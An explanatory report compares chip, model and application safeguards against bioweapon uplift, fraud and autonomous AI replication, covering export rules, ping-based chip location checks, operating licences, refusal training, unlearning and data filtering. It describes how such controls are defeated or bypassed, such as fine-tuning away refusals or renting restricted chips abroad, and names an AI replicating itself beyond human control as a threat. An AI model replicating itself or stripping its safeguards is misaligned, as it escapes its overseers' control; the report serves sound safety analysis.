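# Chip, model and application safeguards against the same AI harm: a comparison

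## The three layers and the questions asked of each

AI safeguards are measures to keep an AI model from causing harm, either through human misuse or through its own actions. Governments and data-centre owners can control the chips a model needs. Developers can shape the model itself or restrict who gets a copy. Whoever offers the model to users can add filters, account checks and monitoring. Most serious proposals combine several of these controls, which differ in who runs them, what they cost and how an attacker gets past them. A control that works well against one harm may also do nothing against another.

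### One model, from chip to user

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a language model released in August 2025, is a convenient example because the company published figures for several of the steps. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres. A single H100 would have needed about 240 years, so developers train models of this size on clusters of many chips wired together.

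Control at this step lies with whoever can supply or withhold the hardware: the chip maker, the government that licenses chip exports, and the owner of the data centre, who is often not the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls firms that provide access to this hardware "compute providers" and describes what they can know about a customer. They know who pays and how much computing the customer uses, and they can probably tell whether a job is training a model or running one. They cannot see what the training data contains, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless the customer shares its code and data with them.

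Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights, stored in a file of about 61 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Training the model took a cluster of chips, but it runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Until release, only the developer has the file. The developer decides what goes into the training data (OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity material), which requests the model learns to refuse, and who receives the file.

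A developer can release a model as a hosted service, which keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents while users send requests and get answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can still do after release: monitor and rate-limit usage, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down.

The alternative is to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer then loses all of those powers over each downloaded copy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b this way and acknowledged in the model card that it would be unable to add protections or withdraw access afterwards. Full open source, as *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines it, also includes the training data and code.

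Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are published. Developers can also release a model in stages. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote that framework, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights last.

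Many models are then fine-tuned, which means training them further, usually with far less computing power than the original training. A fine-tuner who has downloaded the weights chooses the data, hardware and purpose, and is accountable for the result only under any licence and law that apply. When fine-tuning happens through a developer's own service, the developer and the customer share control. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer supplies the base model and computing power and the customer brings specialised data and expertise.

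The last party in the chain is the downstream deployer, a person or firm that builds a product or service on someone else's model. The British defence institute RUSI (2026) distinguishes the model, meaning the trained network with its weights, from the system that results when someone integrates it into something else. The deployer controls the system, but the extent of that control depends on how the model is released. On a hosted model, the provider's basic rules take priority, followed by the deployer's instructions and then the user's. *Prompt Governance* (2026) calls this order a "prompt stack". On a downloaded model, no provider's rules rank above the deployer's, and the deployer also has to build any filters and monitoring the product needs. OpenAI called the document for its downloadable model a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other parties would decide how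 to keep their own systems safe.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Yet deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm would occur. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) bases its division of labour on the same difference, since developers have more expertise and money while deployers know more about how the model is used. Nobody along the chain has both full knowledge and full control.

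### Defining the layers

The three layers follow from these steps.

| Layer | What it covers | Who usually runs it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | AI chips, and the data centres that house them or rent out their computing power | Governments, chip makers, data-centre owners | Export licences; location verification, which checks where an exported chip physically is |
| Model | Safeguards in the weights themselves, and measures that decide who obtains the weights | Developers | Filtering of training data; training a model to refuse; security against theft; restricted release |
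| Application | Everything around a running model | Hosts and downstream deployers | Classifiers; account checks; monitoring; limits on tools and permissions |

A classifier in this sense is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and flags or blocks some of them.

Safeguards can also be sorted by time or by function. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by time, into training, deployment and monitoring after deployment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts them by function, into safeguards that stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, safeguards that keep dangerous people from accessing it, and maintenance that keeps both effective. That scheme suits a company checking its own hosted product, but it groups trained refusals with output classifiers and leaves out protection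 against model theft. A comparison that includes open-weight models needs to separate refusals from classifiers, because a trained refusal is part of the downloaded file, while a classifier stays on the host's machines. Sorting by layer shows who could remove a control and who would have to restore it.

### Three unclear cases

When a control sits on the boundary between layers, it usually helps to ask what it withholds from someone who fails it. A chip-layer control withholds computing power, a model-layer control withholds the weights or an ability they would otherwise contain, and an application-layer control withholds some use of a model that is already running.

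A cloud company's customer identity check, also called "know-your-customer", belongs to the chip layer when the customer rents hardware and to the application layer when the customer pays to use a model that the company runs. Large cloud companies rent out bare hardware, and several also sell access to finished models. Heim and colleagues draw the same line when they define compute providers to include firms that rent out hardware for customers to use as they like but exclude services that offer only ready-made models. A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented chips faces only the chip-layer check.

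Export law already treats identity checks on hardware customers as part of chip control. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, allowed case-by-case licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau. One condition was that the receiving data centre screen its remote customers and limit what it rents to them. An identity check could also belong to the model layer, if a developer used it to decide who may download the weights.

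A developer's screening of fine-tuning jobs is harder to classify, but it belongs to the application layer because it filters what customers may do through a hosted service. A customer uploads training examples, and the developer inspects them, or tests the resulting model, before letting the customer use it. Although fine-tuning changes the weights, the screening is not part of them and does not cover anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy. It does, however, protect a model-layer safeguard. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning services can override the guardrails of hosted models too, so if the screening fails, the model's own refusals may also fail.

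Watermarks, the third case, are hidden patterns that mark material as AI-made, such as a slight preference for certain words or a faint regularity in the pixels of an image. A watermark is an application-layer control when a hosting company adds it as the model runs, and a copy of the model running on someone's own machine won't add it. If the model has been trained to add the watermark itself, it is a model-layer control. Developers can also put a pattern into the weights to help investigators establish which model a suspicious copy came from.

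In each variant, someone else, such as a social network, newsroom or bank, has to look for the watermark and act on it. None of these readers operates the system around the running model or holds its weights. It seems best to assign a watermark to the layer that writes it, since that is where it can be left out, and to treat the reader as an outside party on whom its usefulness depends. A watermark also blocks nothing by itself, so the test of what a control withholds fits it less well than it fits the other two cases.

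### Why the harm has to stay fixed

The question of whether chip controls are better than classifiers is incomplete unless it specifies what the AI system is doing and where. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) takes this point from traditional safety engineering, in which the same humanoid robot needs different precautions in a care home and a factory. The paper applies it to an AI system that acquires resources to run more copies of itself. The copies might be drawing cats, searching for signs of cancer or doing damage, and in the safety engineer's view, nobody can assess the risk without knowing which.

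Three harms serve for the comparison:

- Bioweapon uplift. Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task above what other available means allow, and here the task is making a biological weapon. Few people would try, but a success could kill a great many.
- Fraud. Offenders use AI to deceive people for money, with written messages, imitated voices or faked video. The offenders are numerous, and most of what they ask of a model resembles ordinary work.
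- Autonomous replication. An AI system obtains computing resources, runs copies of itself on them and keeps them going without human help. The party that a safeguard has to stop may then be the model itself.

A control can reduce one of these harms without affecting another. If a developer removes specialised virology from the training data, the model may be less useful to a would-be bioweapon maker, but it will write a fake bank letter as fluently as before, because that takes only general skill with language. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that filtering training data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. Identity checks on people who rent hardware could greatly hinder a system that must rent machines to replicate, but barely affect a fraudster who runs a small model on a home computer.

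The comparison also has to hold the attacker fixed. The AI Security Institute advises developers to state which behaviour a safeguard must prevent and which threat actors it must stop. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies and finds that they vary in detail. Some name only a type, such as "terrorists", while the start-up Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Google DeepMind's policy assumes "low to medium resourced actors" for chemical and biological weapons but "well-resourced state actors" for cyberattacks, so the assumed attacker changes with the harm even within one company.

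For the theft of model weights, Zhang cites a five-level scale of attackers from the research organisation RAND. It runs from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The second level is a single skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. A safeguard that stops this person may be no obstacle to an intelligence service.

Tse and colleagues divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and warn against considering any of them in isolation. When a model's weights are open, a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result, and an ordinary user then needs only to download it. A safeguard inside downloadable weights therefore often has to withstand the most capable attacker willing to share their work, even when the person who does the harm is a novice.

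### Three yardsticks

The first criterion is resistance to circumvention, meaning how much skill, money and time a given attacker needs to get past a control. A narrower term, tamper resistance, applies to safeguards in the model's weights and means how much someone can modify the weights before the blocked ability returns.

An attacker can get past a safeguard by defeating it or bypassing it. An attacker defeats a safeguard when it is present on their route but fails, as when a classifier lets a harmful request through. They bypass it by taking a route that doesn't have it, such as switching to an open-weight model with no classifier after a hosted service refuses them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters on open-weight models. A downloaded copy may have no filter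 to disable, because the person running it never installed one.

Chip controls can also be bypassed. For years, US law did not treat renting computing power as an export, so a company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one abroad. A new rule narrowed this route in November 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

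Defeat and bypass require different remedies and different measurements. A better classifier can address a defeat, but only a control on the attacker's alternative route can stop a bypass. A company can estimate the risk of defeat by paying experts to attack its product, but its own tests can't measure the risk of bypass, which depends on which other models and chips the attacker can access. One person's defeat of a safeguard can also allow others to bypass it. For example, after a team strips a model's refusals, a novice who downloads the stripped version never encounters them.

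The second criterion is the burden on whoever runs the control, including money, staff time, extra computing on every request and lost sales. The benefit often goes to someone else. For example, a data centre pays to check its customers, but the checks benefit people who will never deal with it.

The third criterion is the effect on those who build on models, meaning fine-tuners and downstream deployers. A control that places little burden on its operator may still burden these builders heavily if it withholds weights they would have adapted, blocks legitimate requests from their customers or creates legal duties for them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes them as a large, growing and varied group that includes individual hobbyists as well as companies. A safeguard may also remove knowledge that a specialist product needs, such as virology in software for vaccine laboratories.

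## Controls on chips and data centres

By early December 2026 the United States had two legal controls on AI chips in force: export licensing and a new rule on renting chips out remotely. Nvidia, the dominant maker of these chips, had added a tracking requirement for some foreign customers. Congress was close to making location checks compulsory. Researchers had also designed chips that would stop working without a permit or record the training they performed, but no government yet required them.

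### Export licences

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. An exporter applying for a licence declares which chips it wants to ship, how many, to whom and for what purpose, and BIS approves or refuses the application.

The set of chips that can be exported changes with policy. The US government considers licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that H200 sales help Chinese firms make up a shortage of computing power for training in the short term. The sales were supposed to keep those firms dependent on American designs, but Tang and Tran see no sign that the sales have slowed China's effort to build its own chips.

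A licence covers a transaction, but the chip can be diverted afterwards. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes the problem. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. To trace chips, BIS relies on trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, confessions by companies and occasional visits to foreign sites. It has few staff, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely constrained.

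### The remote-access rule

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers chips that foreign companies rent instead of buying. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

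According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), computing power counts as significant when it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

A cluster of 760 H100s is large for running a model but modest for training one. OpenAI needed 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which 760 H100s could supply in about 115 days. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the threshold and still rent enough chips to train a comparable model in that time. The computing needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling.

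The rule covers some ways of getting around it. It adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share work and data as one. It also applies when a data centre changes its customers after buying the chips, even if their current holder had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

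The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers diversion from those countries unusually likely. Qualifying buyers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report the shipment. While tightening controls on chips, the rule formally abolishes the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and its successor declined to enforce.

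Parts of the rule may change. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main points of dispute. The firm also says the rule's claims about the legal status of past remote-access arrangements are open to challenge. Nvidia has asked Congress to put the remote-access controls into statute.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

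On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as neoclouds, must use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia describes the software as a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of its products (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It is free, and more than 100,000 data-centre chips already run it. Nvidia first marketed it as a way for customers to monitor the health and performance of their own chips. The company says it will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that products are where they should be.

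Nvidia sets the requirement as a condition of doing business and can change it at any time. Only cloud firms must run the check, so a smuggler who buys through a reseller avoids it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace the routes by which restricted chips probably reach China, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

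Nvidia's site visits have had some effect. The company stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, in June 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that this was because Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's inspectors examine some of the boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang also said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. The episode shows how little an inspection may settle, since Nvidia had enough information to end the sales but could not establish what had happened.

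### How many chips are smuggled

Huang acknowledged at the same hearing that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. The number of chips involved is much less certain. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025 combined, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers operating in early 2026.

The firmest evidence of chip smuggling comes from US indictments and investigative journalism, which have exposed more than ten schemes, some of them large. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. The known schemes together give a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Two research organisations, Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, have built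 statistical models from these cases to estimate the total.

These models depend on the share of smuggling that has escaped detection, which nobody can observe. Feldgoise points out how much it matters whether that share is 50% or 90%. At 50%, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and at 90% it is ten times as much. The same court cases can therefore support totals that differ by a factor of five, so the figure of 450,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

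Even the lower end of that range would mean that export licences often fail. They still raise the price of smuggled chips, because middlemen charge for the risk of prosecution. But governments cannot rely on them to keep computing power from a determined buyer with a state's resources or a large company's budget.

### How a ping check works

Location verification is meant to check where a chip is after its export has been licensed. The method that has attracted the most interest uses pings. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

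The limit comes from physics. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so

distance ≤ (300 km per millisecond × round-trip time) ÷ 2.

Each millisecond of round-trip delay therefore allows at most 150 kilometres of distance. Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia, and the trusted server is in nearby Singapore. If the reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 450 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, and closer to 26 through optical fibre, in which light travels about a third more slowly.

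If the reply instead takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, which is far enough to include Shenzhen. But it could just as well be in Johor on a congested network. A fast reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate further. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so the method resists some kinds of deception better than satellite positioning does.

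The example also shows that the result is coarse. A circle of 450 kilometres around Singapore takes in much of peninsular Malaysia and part of Indonesia, so the check would not detect a chip being moved between those areas. Near a border, the reply must arrive sooner. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to exclude a chip across the border. Using more servers can narrow the location, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

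*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that timing is much less precise than satellite positioning but still precise enough to enforce export controls. CSET's researchers also rate ping checks as accurate enough to meet their standard. Export regulators usually need to know which country a chip is in, not its street address.

The key is the weak point because, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract it. The server could then no longer identify which chip had answered. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but these are weak evidence of how well it would work with hundreds of thousands of chips of varying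 age and temperature.

### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most systematic comparison of ways to locate a chip. It covers five methods: inspecting chips on site, having owners mail them in, inspecting them by video, using inventory management software, and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellites, the structure of the network around the chip, or pings.

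The study assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspection and ping checks currently meet all four criteria. Every other method fails on security, and some also fail on verifiability or accuracy. This raises doubts about Nvidia's new requirement, because a service that reports on a customer's own fleet appears to be an inventory tool, and so would fail on security unless Nvidia has secured it better than other inventory tools.

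The researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of the two qualifying methods, inspections and ping checks. In each scenario, they modelled a method's cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any scenario. This makes the result unusually robust to disagreement about the inputs, but it comes from a model, and nobody has yet run ping checks against smugglers at national scale.

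But Feldgoise says ping checks have serious limitations, and the study recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious readings. The researchers would initially let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria. They expect location checks to give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but they think the size of the resulting deterrent can't be known. They don't aim to stop all smuggling, which they consider impossible.

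### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. By December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval the plan needed on 3 December. Politico called this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not published the final text, and the Act was not law.

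One companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and would also cover remote access. The other, the MATCH Act, concerns the machines that make advanced chips.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the main provisions of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. Ping checks are one option, but periodic audits at the buyer's site would also satisfy the requirement, so the bill is less demanding than talk of "tracking" suggests. Companies would have to report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. If Commerce wanted stronger mechanisms,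 it would have two years to assess them and up to two more to impose them.

Rehman objects that audits at predictable times let a dishonest owner move hardware before the inspectors arrive, and that the deadlines are too long. The first criticism is serious because inspections are much less informative when owners expect them. Other researchers also think the work could go faster. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents a set of checks that could be in place in about a year. AI Frontiers reports that a firmware update (a change to the basic software built into a chip) would be enough to add ping checks.

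The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review*, in an article published in November, that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) quotes Foster recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

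This account relies on one congressman's memory of private conversations, and he wants the bill to pass. Foster said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions. But Nvidia's later conduct makes the account easier to believe. When it announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. A year later, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed the software to help prevent smuggling.

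Another objection is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might be serving an American company or might belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. A perfect location check would return the same result in both cases. The check can still help against physical smuggling, for which it was designed, but the remote-access rule has to control who uses the chips from abroad.

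### Who pays

The direct cost of location checks appears to be small. IAPS estimates that a ping scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, because it needs only software on the chips and a modest number of servers. Even a cost many times higher would be small compared with the price of the hardware. The 8,000 chips that went to Russia were worth about $37,500 each, or $300 million in total.

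Complying with export rules is a greater burden than using tracking technology. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which supplies Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported the aim of keeping chips from smugglers, but called the process time-consuming and worried about "vilifying an entire region". The company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get licences. For such a firm, a tracking tool may reduce the burden of export controls by giving regulators a reason to approve sales they would otherwise refuse.

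Outright bans cost the most, and sellers bear the loss. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although Faisal reports that it earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the patterns on chips, expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China, and the MATCH Act could put some of that at risk. Companies lobby over export law because of these losses, which are far larger than the cost of a location check.

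### Proposals that reach further

An operating licence would shut a chip down if it were not renewed, whereas a location check only reports on the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (James Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version in which a regulator issues each chip a signed permit for a limited amount of use. The chip checks the signature, tracks its own use and shuts down when the permit runs out. It does not need an internet connection, because the owner can load the next permit by hand. If a chip is smuggled, the regulator declines to renew its permit.

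Of the more ambitious proposals, operating licences are the closest to practical use. Petrie argues that a firmware update could add support for them to existing chips within about a year, provided the chips have three fairly common security features. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, according to Petrie. The firmware version would still be vulnerable to physical attack. Petrie expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips, so the scheme would hinder someone assembling a large cluster more than someone who needs a single chip.

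The same feature could be abused. Whoever issues the permits can switch off other people's computers, including those of a hospital or an allied government. A thief who stole the signing key could issue permits to anyone, and a failure at the regulator could halt legitimate work. Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Chip Security Act avoids this dispute. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so operating licences would need separate legislation. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from a Washington think tank, asks whether even the bill's milder controls would preserve foreign trust in US technology. An off switch under American control would strain that trust much more.

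Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) makes a second proposal, which would let a developer prove what it had trained. During training, each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a full record of the run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would later collect the fingerprints from a sample of chips and rerun parts of the recorded training to check whether this produces weights with the same fingerprints.

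Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of chips. If one chip in a hundred had taken part in an undeclared training run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The calculation assumes that inspectors sample from a complete register, since a smuggled chip missing from the register would never be selected. The scheme therefore depends on the kind of supply-chain tracking that export enforcement currently lacks.

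Verified training reports are at an earlier stage than operating licences. Shavit's paper is a framework for research, with unsolved problems. Two runs of the same training may differ slightly in their arithmetic, so people could dispute whether a record matches. Someone also has to examine the training record, which contains a developer's most valuable secrets. A government that demanded such records could use them for industrial espionage, and a rival power would suspect it of doing so.

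The most general design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues propose attaching a second processor to each AI chip to monitor the chip's use and enforce rules about it. A sealed, tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The rules could, for instance, cap the computing used in one training run or allow a model to run only after it passed certain tests. Two governments could agree on a rule and check that both obeyed it without showing each other their models. The designers want the whole system to be open source so that anyone could look for hidden functions.

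This is also the least mature of the three. It needs new hardware and an enclosure that can withstand a state with physical possession of the chip, which is much harder than stopping a smuggler. Because the rules can be updated, a system that buyers accepted for limiting the largest training runs could later enforce something they never agreed to. Protection against this depends on who has to approve an update. Open designs help outsiders see what a chip can enforce, but they do not determine who approves updates.

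### What each control reveals

The controls differ most in the information they give to whoever runs them.

| Control | Place | Owner or customer | Quantity | Type of workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Declared destination | Declared buyer and user | Chips shipped | Declared purpose only |
| Remote-access rule | The data centre | Customer's headquarters and parent company | Computing power supplied | No |
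| Fleet Intelligence | Location of enrolled chips | The cloud firm, not its customers | Chips enrolled | Health and performance data only |
| Ping check | Maximum distance from a server | No, only which chip replied | Chips that reply | No |
| Operating licence | No | Permit holder | Use allowed per chip | No |
| Verified training report | No | The reporting developer | Computing used in training | Training, in detail |
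| Flexible guarantee | If the rules require it | If the rules require it | Yes | Yes |

Export licences and location checks do not show what people ask a model to do. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip, and a ping to that chip returns the same result whether its user is planning vaccine research, writing fake letters from a bank or leaving it idle. The owner of the data centre does not normally see the requests either. Verified training reports cover only training, so they do not show how people later use the model.

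Flexible guarantees are a partial exception. Because the second processor monitors the work of the AI chip, it could in principle block a particular model unless an approved classifier was running alongside it. The hardware would then enforce an application-layer safeguard, and anyone who ran downloaded weights on such a chip could not simply leave it out. The many chips already in use have no such processor and would still run downloaded models without requiring a classifier.

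## Safeguards built into model weights

Most chip controls cannot reveal what people ask a model to do, so developers also try to make the model less useful for causing harm. They can change what the weights contain or control who receives them.

A safeguard built into a model's weights is included when someone downloads them, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. Researchers therefore judge these safeguards mainly by how much retraining it takes to remove them.

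### Refusal training and unlearning

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text from the internet and elsewhere. In refusal training, which comes later, the developer gives the model harmful requests and adjusts the weights until it reliably refuses them. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to discuss a dangerous virus may still contain a great deal of information about it.

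Refusals are therefore easy to remove. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo them, and that even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to a survey by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026).

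In unlearning, the developer adjusts a finished model's weights to try to remove its knowledge of a chosen topic while keeping everything else. A related method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal signals whenever they begin to represent the topic.

Most unlearning seems to hide knowledge without erasing it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which leading methods failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed topic. Those examples could not have taught the model the topic again, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

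### Training for tamper resistance

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a safeguard working even if an attacker modifies the model's weights. In a common version, the developer repeatedly simulates attempts to restore the blocked ability and adjusts the weights so that these attempts achieve little. Ideally, removing the safeguard would take almost as much work as training a new model.

Researchers usually measure resistance in steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. A survey by Casper and colleagues found that inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps. The two units differ, but Casper and colleagues conclude that outside testing has consistently broken defences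 that looked durable in their inventors' own tests. Defences that lasted longer tended to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Safeguards built into model weights may be vulnerable partly because developers train the model against a narrow class of attacks, while an attacker can choose any method. Tamper resistance is also limited because an attacker who finds a safeguard too expensive to remove can train a comparable model from scratch, and the price of doing so keeps falling.

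### Filtering the training data

In the fourth method, the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject from the data before training the model. The model never learns the subject, so an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover and has to teach the model the subject from the beginning.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, ICLR 2026) is the most thorough public test of this idea. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The models had the same design and amount of training, and differed only in whether and how the data was filtered, so the researchers could trace differences in ability to the filter.

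The full filter has two stages. The first searches every document for terms typical of writing about dangerous biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. In the second, a small classifier sorts the rest into technical writing on the subject and harmless text, such as advice to cover a cough to avoid spreading pathogens. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model did. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

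The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The "strong" version was simpler: it discarded every document that the word search caught, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% from a short final phase that used higher-quality text. The "weak" version was identical in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. Both versions discarded a lot of harmless text because the researchers preferred that to missing dangerous documents.

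The effect of filtering training data was measured with WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover biology that someone would need before working on a weapon, but the answers are harmless in themselves. Models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing the options. When they could see the options, filtering still lowered their scores, though less than circuit breaking did.

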